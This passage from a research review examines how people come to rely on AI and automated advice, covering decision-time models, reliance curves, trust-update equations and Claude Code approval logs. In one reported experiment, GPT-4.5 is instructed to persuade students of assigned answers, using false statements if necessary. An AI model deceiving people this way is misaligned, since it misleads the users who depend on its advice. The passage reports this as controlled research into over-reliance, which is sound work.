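In their version, called the linear ballistic accumulator, each answer has its own running total of evidence. When two aircraft appear, the totals for "conflict" and "no conflict" both start to rise. The participant gives the answer whose total first reaches its threshold. The response time is

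T = t₀ + (b − k)/v,

where the symbols refer to the winning answer:

- b is the threshold, the amount of evidence the person requires before answering.
- k is the level at which the total starts.
- v is the accumulation rate, the speed at which evidence builds up. Its counterpart in some related models is the drift rate.
- t₀ is the non-decision time, which the person needs to take in the display and press a key.

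The starting level and the rate vary randomly from one trial to the next, so the same person can take different times over identical pairs of aircraft and sometimes get an easy pair wrong.

Suppose two aircraft are on course for a conflict. Evidence for each answer starts at zero, the threshold for each is 1.5, and non-decision time is 0.3 seconds. Without advice, evidence for "conflict" builds up at 1.0 per second and evidence for "no conflict" at 0.6. The "conflict" total reaches the threshold first, after 1.5 seconds, so the participant answers correctly after 1.8 seconds.

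Advice can change this race by speeding up the recommended answer (excitation) or slowing down the other one (inhibition). In this invented example, either effect changes the affected answer's rate by 0.3.

| | Rate for "conflict" | Rate for "no conflict" | Time of correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.80 s |
| Right advice, excitation | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.45 s |
| Wrong advice, excitation | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.80 s |
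| Right advice, inhibition | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.80 s |
| Wrong advice, inhibition | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.44 s |

Inhibition produces the pattern found in the experiment. Right advice holds back the wrong answer, which makes mistakes less likely but does not speed up the right answer. Wrong advice holds back the right answer, so participants take longer to reach it. It also leaves the two rates close together, so random variation more often leads participants to choose the wrong answer.

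When the researchers fitted the model to the participants' decisions, they found strong inhibition, weak excitation and little change in thresholds. This suggests that participants used the advice mainly to rule out the other answer and still needed evidence from the aircraft before responding.

The model can also separate different causes of the same delay. Take the unaided participant who answered in 1.8 seconds, and suppose that she now takes 2.3. Any of the following changes would be enough:

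- She has become more cautious, and her threshold has risen from 1.5 to 2.0.
- The evidence is less clear to her, and her rate for the correct answer has fallen from 1.0 to 0.75.
- The display takes half a second longer to read, and her non-decision time has risen from 0.3 to 0.8.

Researchers need to know a person's accuracy to tell whether she took longer to decide because she was more cautious, had weaker evidence or was using a slower display. Greater caution should make her more accurate and weaker evidence less accurate, while a slower display should make no difference. Researchers therefore fit the model to errors and correct responses together, and look at the whole spread of decision times as well as the average.

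This takes far more data than most workplaces can supply for one person. A physician who sees thirty alerts in three weeks would not provide enough decisions, let alone enough mistakes. In such settings, Strickland and colleagues suggest looking for the pattern that accompanied inhibition in their results, in which correct advice improves accuracy and wrong advice reduces accuracy and slows people down.

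Another common version is the drift-diffusion model, which *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) describes as random motion between two fixed boundaries. A single running total of evidence moves towards one answer or the other. *A race to belief* (2025) used this type of model to study whether people would rather consult an AI system or another person. On questions of knowledge, evidence moved towards the AI system at an average rate of 1.26. On social questions, it moved towards the human at 0.70, and the boundaries were further apart. The estimated starting point was the same for both, which suggests that people did not begin with a stronger leaning towards AI on questions of knowledge. The higher rate and closer boundaries would both make choices on those questions faster. However, the study concerns the choice of an adviser, and someone who quickly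 chooses an AI system might still reject its answer.

### Aids that are right 75% or 95% of the time

Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, used the aircraft task again to test whether people handle advice differently when it is more reliable. One aid was right 75% of the time and the other 95%. As before, correct responses were slower when the advice was wrong than on matched unaided trials. The 75% aid had smaller effects on choices and response times, and participants trusted it less.

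The less trusted aid did not slow people more, which counts against the view that slow responses show distrust. People seem to have taken longer to reject wrong advice when they gave it more weight to begin with. A slow rejection can therefore be a sign of trust, even if a slow acceptance is a sign of doubt. These effects may cancel out when researchers average acceptances and rejections together.

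In the fitted model, people also treated the 75% aid mainly as an adviser, whereas the 95% aid's recommendation counted directly as evidence for an answer, which gave that aid more power to trigger a response. Participants who used advice more in this direct way also reported more trust. In the earlier experiment with the 90% aid, reported trust had no significant relationship with the gain in accuracy from right advice or with the cost of wrong advice in accuracy or time. That experiment had 24 participants and could easily have missed a moderate relationship, but the contrast suggests that the model may reveal signs of trust that raw times do not.

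Giving more weight to the 95% aid was probably sensible. Unaided participants in the earlier experiment were right 89% of the time. If the later participants were about as accurate on their own, they would have done better by always following the 95% aid than by working alone, and considerably worse by always following the 75% aid.

### Time pressure

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens using a list of logical rules. The AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw its recommendation with each puzzle, some saw it only after giving a first answer, some received a random mixture of assistance, and some had no help. Participants under time pressure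 saw one countdown for the session and another for the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle.

In the first experiment, 159 participants worked with and without the timers in alternating blocks. The timers reduced the average time per puzzle from 63 to 41 seconds for people with no AI help, and from 48 to 39 seconds for people who saw the recommendation with the puzzle. The average for the unaided group is imprecise, but it shows that people can work much faster under time pressure even without AI advice.

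Participants who had worked under time pressure also kept much of their faster pace in later blocks without timers. Anyone who timed only those later blocks could have mistaken this habit for confidence in the AI system.

Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 316 people, each of whom worked either with timers or without them. People who saw the recommendation with the puzzle followed inferior or wrong recommendations more often under time pressure than without it. Under time pressure, they were also faster than people who had to answer first. Without time pressure, people took about the same time with each kind of assistance. The extra reliance came from the timers, since the AI system was equally accurate in both conditions and participants had no additional evidence in its favour.

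People who followed more of the poor recommendations tended to answer faster. Participants who over-relied in the first half of the session were more likely to do so in the second, so some people may have a stable tendency to follow advice quickly. A researcher could use decision times to help identify these people, but would need to see how they respond to wrong advice before concluding that they rely on the system too much.

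Reliance also rose slightly under time pressure in *Stuck on Suggestions*, the later pathology experiment, but the effect may not hold in other settings. Swaroop and colleagues cite research in which time pressure raised or lowered reliance depending on the task and on when the pressure began.

### Following advice without saving time

Employers often introduce algorithms hoping that staff will work faster. In *Algorithm Reliance, Fast and Slow*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider point out that workers decide both whether to follow an algorithm's advice and how quickly to do so. They tested both decisions in an experiment with roughly 400 participants (the figure is from the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*).

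Participants recommended jokes to simulated customers. For each customer, they saw ratings of four jokes and chose one of eight others. They earned money for jokes that the customer liked and for serving customers quickly. Some participants had a superior algorithm, some had an inferior one, and some had none. The researchers also varied how fast customers arrived. In the busier condition, a new customer appeared every eight seconds on average. The session consisted of five rounds of five minutes each.

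*Algorithm Reliance* reports that participants were more willing to use the algorithm when it was better and when they were busier. But they served customers faster than people without an algorithm only when the algorithm was superior and the load was high. In every condition, they would have earned more by working faster.

The screen design helps explain how someone could rely on the algorithm without saving time. Participants had to press a button to see its suggestion, which the program then selected for them. A participant could study the customer's ratings for twenty seconds, press the button, compare the suggestion with her own idea and submit the suggestion. She would have followed the advice after doing nearly all the work of deciding for herself. If researchers timed her only from the button press, she would appear to have accepted the suggestion almost at once.

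At least among participants with the superior algorithm and a high load, shorter times accompanied growing reliance. They worked especially quickly in later rounds, when they increasingly defaulted to the algorithm's suggestions. Clare Snyder, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that employers cannot expect efficiency until workers have had time to learn how well an algorithm performs. Employers who measure the time saved in the first week may therefore underestimate how much time a good algorithm will eventually save.

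In busy services, the time a customer waits can also differ greatly from the time a worker spends deciding. The participants' time bonus depended on the customer's whole wait, including time in the queue. Suppose customers arrive exactly every eight seconds and a worker takes ten seconds over each. The first customer waits ten seconds for a recommendation, but the twentieth waits 48 because a queue has built up. If the worker took eight seconds instead, no queue would form and the twentieth customer's wait would fall by 40 seconds. A large change in waiting times can therefore result from a small change in how quickly people accept advice.

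### When the machine is slow to answer

Recommendations can take time to arrive. Suppose a physician asks a chatbot a question. The first word of its answer appears after 9 seconds and the last after 25, and she acts on the answer 40 seconds after asking. The chatbot's response delay is 9 seconds. Her decision time is 31 seconds counted from the first word, or 15 counted from the last. A log of only her question and her action would show 40 seconds, and researchers could mistake the server's delay for her hesitation. They therefore need to record when she asks, when the first and last words appear, and when she acts.

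The machine's delay can also affect what people think of its advice. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants in total. In the first two, participants imagined working in university admissions or sales and judged predictions from a colleague or an algorithm. The researchers described each prediction as arriving quickly or slowly, with phrases such as "immediately" and "after a long pause". Participants rated slow predictions from colleagues as more accurate than fast ones, but slow predictions from algorithms as less accurate. They were also less willing to use slow algorithmic predictions.

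The speed of a prediction had a small effect on how accurate people thought algorithms were. In the third study, participants rated the accuracy of slow algorithmic predictions at 4.69 out of 7 and fast ones at 4.91. For predictions by human colleagues, the ratings were 4.85 for slow and 3.34 for fast.

The third study also suggested an explanation. Participants took a long delay as a sign of effort for both humans and algorithms, but 81% thought predicting sales was difficult for a human, whereas 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. Effort made a colleague's prediction seem better but didn't improve how participants saw an algorithm's. When the researchers described some predictions as difficult because little information was available, participants judged the slow ones to be more accurate than the fast ones.

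A more recent experiment from New York University appears to contradict the main finding. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing or advice tasks to complete with a chatbot whose answers began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful, giving them an average of 5.76 out of 7, compared with 6.09 among those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 among those who waited 20. They also found the answers less useful than people who waited 9 seconds did. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 thought the system was thinking or processing.

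The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Tan and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted the information, and found no significant effect of delay. Delay also did not affect how often people sent prompts or copied text. An answer can seem more thoughtful without anyone relying on it more. NYU Tandon's summary of the study, *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, reasonably warns that people may place undue trust in slower systems, but the experiment did not find that they did.

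The tasks and delays also differed between the studies. Efendić and colleagues mostly studied predictions, which people expect an algorithm to make easily. Drafting an article or weighing up a job offer may seem harder for a machine, so people may take a pause as a sign of useful effort. This would fit the results for difficult predictions, but it remains a guess because Tan and colleagues did not ask how difficult people thought the tasks were for the chatbot. Participants in the New York experiment waited for a known length of time, whereas those in the early prediction studies read that there had been a wait of unspecified length. Participants in the prediction studies also saw fast and slow predictions side by side, which made speed easier to notice.

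Other studies suggest that the setting matters. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people took a chatbot's visible thinking time as a sign of effort, and those who used a version designed to give expert support said they trusted its suggestions more and were more willing to accept them. But in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 31 of 54 participants preferred the virtual character that answered after 1.5 seconds, and 33 most disliked the one that took 6.5 seconds. A six-second delay is long in a conversation but may not be for someone waiting for a draft.

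In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied delays on a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. For some repeated questions, the site randomly showed either a new answer, which appeared gradually as the system wrote it, or a stored answer, which appeared at once. The same text won 57% of the votes that picked a winner when it appeared gradually, but 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called it superficial or incorrect more often when it appeared at once. Among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones did no better, so people may be responding more to seeing an answer being written than to the length of the wait. Visitors voted only on which answer was better, so the results do not show whether anyone went on to rely on it.

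Experience can make people more sensitive to delays. In their fifth study, Efendić and colleagues showed 236 people twelve football predictions from an algorithm. Half read that each prediction had come quickly, and the other half read that each had come slowly. The fast group rated the quality of the first prediction 0.44 points higher than the slow group did on a seven-point scale. By the twelfth, the gap had grown to 0.78 points, mainly because the slow group's ratings had fallen.

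## Gains and losses of reliance over repeated recommendations

In the football experiment, participants' opinion of a slow algorithm fell within only twelve predictions. The share of recommendations that people follow can change just as quickly. Researchers track it with a reliance curve, which plots reliance against people's amount of experience with a system.

### Building a reliance curve

In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants work through a series of problems, answering each one before and after seeing advice from an AI system. After each final answer, they learn whether they and the system were right, and rate their trust in the system from 0 to 10 based on everything they have seen so far.

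To plot reliance, the researcher calculates the switch rate across all participants for their first problem, then their second, and so on. Suppose there are 40 participants. On the first problem, 20 disagree with the system and 12 of them switch, a rate of 60%. On the tenth, 16 disagree and 12 switch, a rate of 75%. The rate rises by 15 percentage points even though the same number of people switch, because the number who disagree and keep their own answer falls from eight to four.

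The order of the problems matters as well. If the tenth problem is the same for everyone and unusually hard, more people will switch on it even if they have learned nothing about the system. Giving each participant the problems in a different random order prevents this.

An average curve can also make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose five operators follow every recommendation at first, then stop for good, one each after cases 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The group's curve falls in even steps from 100% to zero, although each operator stopped all at once.

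### Five conversations with a chatbot

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how reliance on a chatbot changed over five conversations in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions with two options each, half of them about physics, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and the students got only 49% right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window. After each conversation, the student answered the question again and then learned the correct answer.

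The adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model. The researchers instructed it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false statements if necessary. They told the students only that they would talk to "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time with one group of students, half the time with another, and never with a third. It disagreed with the student's own answer in two of the four. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed, and it was right for about half the students in each group. Differences between the groups in that conversation should therefore reflect what students had learned about the adviser in the first four.

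The table shows how often students switched to the adviser's answer after disagreeing with it. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which 128 students went through the same procedure but never learned the correct answers.

| Adviser's record | 1st conversation | 4th conversation | 5th conversation | 5th conversation, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
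| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, the groups moved apart within four conversations. The figures for the first and fourth conversations are uncertain because only about half of each group disagreed with the adviser in any one conversation, so each percentage comes from about 20 students. The margin of error is roughly plus or minus 18 percentage points for the 80% figure and 22 for the 56% figure. The figures for the two conversations also come largely from different students, since only about a third of those who disagreed in the first would have disagreed in the fourth. The order was random, so this adds noise but shouldn't bias the curve up or down. The fifth conversation is better evidence because everyone disagreed with the adviser. The difference there between 95% and 61% was statistically significant.

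Students with the always-wrong adviser seem to have regained some of their trust between the fourth conversation and the fifth, when the rate rose from 35% to 61%. The choice of questions is a more likely explanation. The first four conversations were about questions on which the student had been most confident, with an average confidence of 91%. The fifth was about one on which she had been least confident, and the average was 21%. Jones and colleagues calculate how often people would switch by chance as

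(1 − c)/2,

where c is the person's confidence in her first answer, from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. This gives about 5% for the earlier questions and 40% for the last one. Students therefore followed the always-wrong adviser about 30 points more often than chance in the fourth conversation and 21 points more often in the fifth, which gives no sign of a recovery.

### The role of feedback

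Without feedback, students followed the adviser in the fifth conversation equally often whether it had been right or wrong in the previous four. The rate also did not change systematically over those four conversations. When the researchers asked afterwards how often the adviser had said incorrect things, on a scale from 1 to 7, these students gave the always-wrong adviser an average of 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0. With feedback, the averages were 5.6 and 3.0. Students without feedback seem to have mildly doubted the always-wrong adviser but still accepted its answers, so researchers using only a questionnaire would have overestimated their caution.

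In the same experiment, students accepted the always-right adviser's answers more often than the always-wrong adviser's from the first conversation, before either adviser had a record. A researcher could easily mistake this difference between groups for learning. Over the first four conversations without feedback, students accepted the always-right adviser's answer in 83% of disagreements and the always-wrong adviser's in 53%. Across the two experiments, students accepted the adviser's answer in 84% of first-conversation disagreements when it argued for the right answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one. Students could apparently spot some bad arguments on questions where they felt sure of their answer.

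This also changes how we should read the first experiment. The always-right and always-wrong advisers were 24 points apart at the start and 60 points apart by the fourth conversation, so learning accounts for at most 36 points of the final gap. That figure is rough because the groups were so small.

Jones and colleagues ran a third experiment, with 420 students, to address two weaknesses in the earlier experiments. They randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, instead of comparing groups tested at different times as they had before. For the fifth question, they used the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued against that answer. Among students who received feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer if the adviser had always been right before, and 21% did so if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were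 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Students therefore needed feedback to discount a bad adviser, even when they were confident in their own answers.

Part of the fall in reliance could have occurred because GPT-4.5 sometimes stopped defending its assigned answer, and students rarely chose that answer when this happened. When assigned a wrong answer, the language models across the experiments stopped defending it in 1.9% of first conversations and 13.3% of fifth conversations. But this can't explain much of the fall in the first experiment, because students in the second experiment talked to the same model and their reliance did not fall.

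Feedback is not always necessary, either. Jones and colleagues cite earlier research in which people guessed the dates of historical events and learned which human advisers were good without being told the answers. An adviser who dates the United States constitution to 1450, for example, is clearly unreliable. Advice is harder to judge when it concerns a choice between two plausible options, and a chatbot can give a convincing reason for either.

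Outside the laboratory, people often get feedback late or not at all. Someone who takes financial or dietary advice may wait months for a result, which many other things will also affect. If a chatbot helps with a job application that fails, the applicant can't easily tell whether its advice was at fault. Advice about a quarrel with a friend may never prove clearly right or wrong. Experiments with immediate feedback will probably show people correcting their reliance sooner than they would in these situations.

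### When people rely from the first recommendation

In a study by Jones and colleagues, most students accepted the automated adviser's answer the first time they disagreed with it. The researchers had expected students to be wary at first and to rely on the adviser once it had proved reliable. They concluded that people mostly start with high trust and lose it when they see mistakes.

In their fourth experiment, 263 people recruited online discussed questions with either GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, or another participant, and everyone received feedback. When people disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of them and human advisers persuaded 50%. After four conversations in which the adviser had always been right, the figures were 90% and 51%, but neither increase was statistically significant.

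This comparison probably understates the effect of the model's good record. The adviser argued for the right answer in 80% of the first-conversation disagreements but in only half of the final ones, so its task became harder. When the researchers used only first conversations with advisers who were right half the time, the model's rate rose from 74% to 90%. The increase was statistically significant, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and a different version of it gave a weaker result. A good record seems to have made people rely on the model somewhat more, although their reliance started so high that it had little room to increase.

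High initial reliance may also be specific to conversational advice. In the third experiment, some students saw only a one-line message stating which answer was correct, with no reasons. Among those who received feedback, only about 30% followed the message the first time they disagreed with it. By the fourth question, the rate was 28% for messages that had always been right and 4% for those that had always been wrong. A sepsis alert or a portfolio prompt looks more like this message than like a chatbot that can answer objections.

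People who rely on the recommendations from the start, such as operators with a strong automation bias, have a time to reliance close to zero. For them, the time to withdrawal is more informative. It runs from first reliance until the operator meets a stated criterion for having stopped following the advice.

Five conversations are too few to measure this interval for most people. A researcher might count an operator as having withdrawn once she rejects the advice in three consecutive disagreements. The students had only three disagreements each, so one who followed the adviser even once could not meet this criterion. Most students' times to withdrawal would be censored, and without feedback they showed no sign of beginning to withdraw.

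For withdrawal, it makes sense to count the errors an operator has seen as well as the cases. Students with the always-wrong adviser had seen three errors before their fourth conversation. An aid that is right 90% of the time takes about 30 cases to make three errors, or 15 days on a ward with two cases a day, and the staff may not learn about each error immediately. They would also see about 27 correct recommendations in that time, which could restore some of the trust they lost because of the errors.

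### How successes and failures change trust

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how much trust people gain or lose after each recommendation. Seventy-five participants looked at 150 pictures and later completed 40 trials, in each of which they had to say which of two pictures they had seen before. They made their own choice, saw an automated aid's choice and made a final choice. They then learned whether their final choice was right and rated their trust in the aid on a scale the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it made mistakes but not how often.

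| Own choice | Aid's choice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

On these averages, it took about three right recommendations to make up for one wrong one. Earlier experiments had found a similar imbalance, but with very few failures. In one that Yang and colleagues describe, Lee and Moray (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials, only two of which had faults. People might have reacted strongly to those faults because they were so rare. Yang and colleagues found that failures still had a larger effect than successes when the 70% aid made 12 mistakes in 40 trials.

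The imbalance could be reasonable. Suppose a participant has seen three right recommendations and one wrong one, and estimates that the aid is right 75% of the time. Her estimate rises to 80% (four out of five) if the next recommendation is right and falls to 60% (three out of five) if it is wrong. The fall is three times as large as the rise, although she gives every case the same weight.

When participants' initial answer was right and the aid was wrong, those who kept their answer lowered their trust in the aid by 3.7 points, while those who switched to the aid's answer lowered it by 5.0. This difference is harder to justify, because the aid made the same kind of mistake in both cases. Someone who catches a system's errors may therefore keep more trust in it than she would if she had accepted them.

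By the end, average trust was 56.6 for the 70% reliable aid, 73.8 for the 80% reliable aid and 81.6 for the 90% reliable aid. Yang and colleagues found no significant evidence that the aid's overall reliability changed how strongly people reacted to a single success or failure. Final trust seems to have differed mainly because the groups saw different numbers of failures, from 12 with the least reliable aid to four with the most reliable. Participants first rated their trust after the first trial, so the researchers could not tell how much that trial had changed it.

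The ratings measure trust, not reliance, but participants' choices give some evidence about reliance. Over the 40 trials, 63 of the 75 participants gave up a right answer for the aid's wrong one at least once, and 72 kept a wrong answer at least once when the aid was right. Most participants therefore both over-relied and under-relied on the aid within about ten minutes, so describing them as simply too trusting or too sceptical would be misleading.

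*It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* studied repeated advice on more complicated decisions. People made a series of legal decisions with advice from an AI model, and the experiment varied whether the model was accurate and whether its explanations were human-like, to see how each affected trust over time. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Kahr and colleagues found that a model's accuracy and a person's previous experience with it both strongly affect reliance. When the decision is a number, such as the length of a prison sentence, researchers can calculate a weight of advice for almost every case. This gives them more points on each person's reliance curve than yes-or-no decisions do, where they can use only the cases in which the person and the model disagree.

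*X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to follow people over several sessions. It describes a system that answers questions about how a computer-vision program recognises body parts and actions in photographs. The researchers measured eight people's "reliance" on the program after every session. Reliance had improved significantly after 2.5 sessions for the program's simplest process, which detects body parts directly from the image, and after 4.5 sessions for two processes that infer a part from its surroundings or its smaller components. The half-sessions are presumably averages, since the measurements came at the end of sessions.

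Akula and colleagues, however, use "reliance" to mean how accurately people can predict what the program will get right and wrong. Someone who correctly predicts that it will fail could score highly without ever following its answers. With eight people, the figures are also too uncertain to indicate how long others would take. The study does suggest that learning a system's weaknesses can take several sessions, whereas the students in the chatbot experiments were already accepting advice in their first conversation.

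### Logs from everyday use

Experiments rarely last long enough to show how reliance changes over hundreds of uses, but companies that run AI systems can follow use for much longer through their logs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, a program that writes, edits and runs software on a user's instructions. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could choose full auto-approval instead.

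People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time. More experienced users also interrupted the program more often, stopping it partway through its work in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the program starts working until it stops.

Anthropic suggests that new users check each action beforehand and so have little need to interrupt, but as they gain experience, they let the program work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that experienced users are as careful as new ones. A user has more opportunities to interrupt when the program works for ten minutes without asking for approval than when a turn lasts thirty seconds. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks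 that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges.

The Claude Code logs show when people stop approving individual steps, which is only one kind of reliance. A programmer who lets Claude Code work unattended may still test all of its code before using it. Another may approve each step without reading it and never look at the result. In the logs, the first programmer would appear to rely on Claude Code more, although she checks its work far more thoroughly.

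### Why the curve might rise if nobody changed

Users with 750 sessions are not the same group as users with fewer than 50, and this difference alone could produce the entire gradual rise in auto-approval that Anthropic interprets as a sign that trust builds steadily. Suppose that half of all new users choose auto-approval in 40% of their sessions from the first day, and the other half never use it. The average for new users is 20%. If everyone in the second half stops using the program before their 750th session, the average among those who remain is 40%, although no one has changed their behaviour.

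The users at the far end of the curve were unusual. The analysis covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so someone would have needed to average about five sessions a day for five months to reach 750. Such heavy users may have wanted the program to work on its own from the start.

The program also improved during this period. Among Anthropic's own staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Users with hundreds of sessions may have approved more because the program had improved, which would be a sensible response to new evidence and not simply an effect of experience. Anthropic notes that the program's longest turns lengthened smoothly over several months and did not jump when new models appeared, so better models are probably not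 the only cause. However, that trend covers all users and does not show why any of them chose auto-approval.

Changes in what people use the program for can have the same effect. A new user might first try it on important software at work and later use it mostly for small personal projects, where mistakes matter less. She would approve more actions automatically even if her opinion of the program had not changed.

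The effects of settings are especially hard to separate from those of trust. The program asked for approval by default, so some users may have wanted auto-approval immediately but taken weeks to discover it. Someone who turns it on and leaves it on makes one decision, but the logs count it in every later session. The curve of auto-approved sessions could climb for months because people made that decision at different times, even if each made it abruptly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most individual and team plans have started with automated checks in place of approval prompts since 14 August 2026, so a curve drawn from later data would partly reflect the company's choice of default.

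Following the same users would answer several of these questions. A researcher could take everyone who signed up in a given month and record the first session in which each person used auto-approval, whether they kept using it, and when they left. These records would show whether individuals changed between their early and late sessions, and whether people who left had used auto-approval less than those who stayed. People who left before trying it would count as censored.

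Even then, each user gains experience while the program improves. The researcher could partly separate these effects by comparing people who reached their hundredth session before a new model appeared with people who reached it after. If the second group approved more actions automatically, experience could not be the reason, though the groups might still differ in other ways. The company could isolate the effect of the default setting by varying it at random among new users.

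A large dataset is of little use for measuring how a person's reliance changes if it contains few sessions from each person. A later analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each. That is plenty for comparing groups, but too few to show a change in behaviour for most users.

Logs also rarely show whether an approval was a mistake. Anthropic's article on the new default reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. One approval prompt in each session showed a plainly dangerous command, so approving it was clearly a mistake. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing approval prompts, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their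 own projects. The decline is consistent with people checking less as harmless prompts accumulate. But if testers who approved everything quickly also got through more prompts, they would make up a larger share of those who saw the dangerous command late, and the rejection rate would fall even if nobody became less careful. Researchers could check this by showing each tester several dangerous commands at different points in the same session.

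## Mathematical models of how fast trust and reliance change

An operator's time to reliance depends on the criterion the researcher chose, how close the operator was to it at the start, and how quickly she changed. A mathematical model can separate these factors. The researcher assumes a rule for how trust or reliance changes after each case, then finds the parameter values that best fit the data. One of these parameters is usually a rate of change, which the researcher can compare across people and systems.

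### The adjustment rule and its half-life

The simplest rule is

new trust = old trust + λ × (observed performance − old trust).

Trust and performance both run from 0 to 1, and λ (lambda) is the share of the gap between them that the operator closes after each case. If the system performs at 0.90 and her trust rises from 0.50 to 0.54, she has closed 0.04 of a 0.40 gap, so λ is 0.1.

Suppose performance stays the same. After each case a share 1 − λ of the gap remains, so after n cases the share is (1 − λ)ⁿ. The half-life is the number of cases at which half the gap is left:

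(1 − λ)ⁿ = 0.5, so n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − λ).

With λ = 0.1 this gives 6.6, so the operator closes half the gap in about 7 cases. Replacing 0.5 with 0.1 gives 21.9, so she closes 90% of the gap in about 22 cases.

The half-life does not depend on an operator's initial trust. The three hypothetical operators below all use an aid whose performance stays at 0.95, and the researcher's criterion is a trust level of 0.8.

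| Operator | Starting trust | λ | Half-life | Meets the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.1 | 7 cases | At once |
| B | 0.20 | 0.1 | 7 cases | Case 16 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.032 | 21 cases | Case 16 |

Operators A and B adjust at the same rate, but only A meets the criterion immediately. B and C meet it on the same case, although B adjusts three times as fast as C. Using the criterion alone to judge which operators adjust quickly would therefore give the wrong answer.

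Real aids are right or wrong on each case, so observed performance is 1 or 0. With λ = 0.1 and trust at 0.9, a right recommendation raises trust by 0.01 and a wrong one lowers it by 0.09. The rule can therefore produce the kind of imbalance that Yang and colleagues found, even though it gives failures no extra weight.

Several researchers have proposed versions of this rule. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes one by Jonker and Treur, in which the change in trust is proportional to the difference between experience and trust. Gao and Lee applied the same form to both the operator's trust in the automation and her confidence in doing the task herself. In their model, she prefers the automation when her trust exceeds her self-confidence.

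Their version links how fast trust changes to when behaviour changes. Suppose two operators start with trust of 0.4 in an aid that performs at 0.9, and both have a λ of 0.1. If their self-confidence stays at 0.7 and 0.85 respectively, the first operator's trust overtakes her self-confidence at case 9 and the second's at case 22. Their trust follows the same curve, yet the second operator begins to rely on the aid more than twice as late. A researcher who fitted the rule only to their choices could easily conclude that she was slower to trust.

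### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray made the best-known early attempt to fit such a model, using the 1992 pasteurisation experiment mentioned earlier. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could run each by hand or automatically. According to Yang and colleagues, they completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

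Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, restate the equation that Lee and Moray fitted to these ratings. With the constants multiplied out, it is

trust now = 0.570 × previous trust
− 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × previous fault
+ 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × previous performance.

A full statement of the model adds random noise. The terms have the following meanings:

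- **Previous trust** is the rating after the last trial. The operator carries over 57% of it.
- **Fault** is the size of the pump's error, coded from 1 (the pump is off by 15%) to 4 (off by 35%). A fault lowers trust at once. The positive term for the previous fault makes trust recover faster on the next trial than the carry-over alone would allow.
- **Performance** is the efficiency of the whole plant from 0 to 100, which reflects the operator's work as well as the pump's. Good performance raises trust, and the small negative term offsets part of that rise one trial later.

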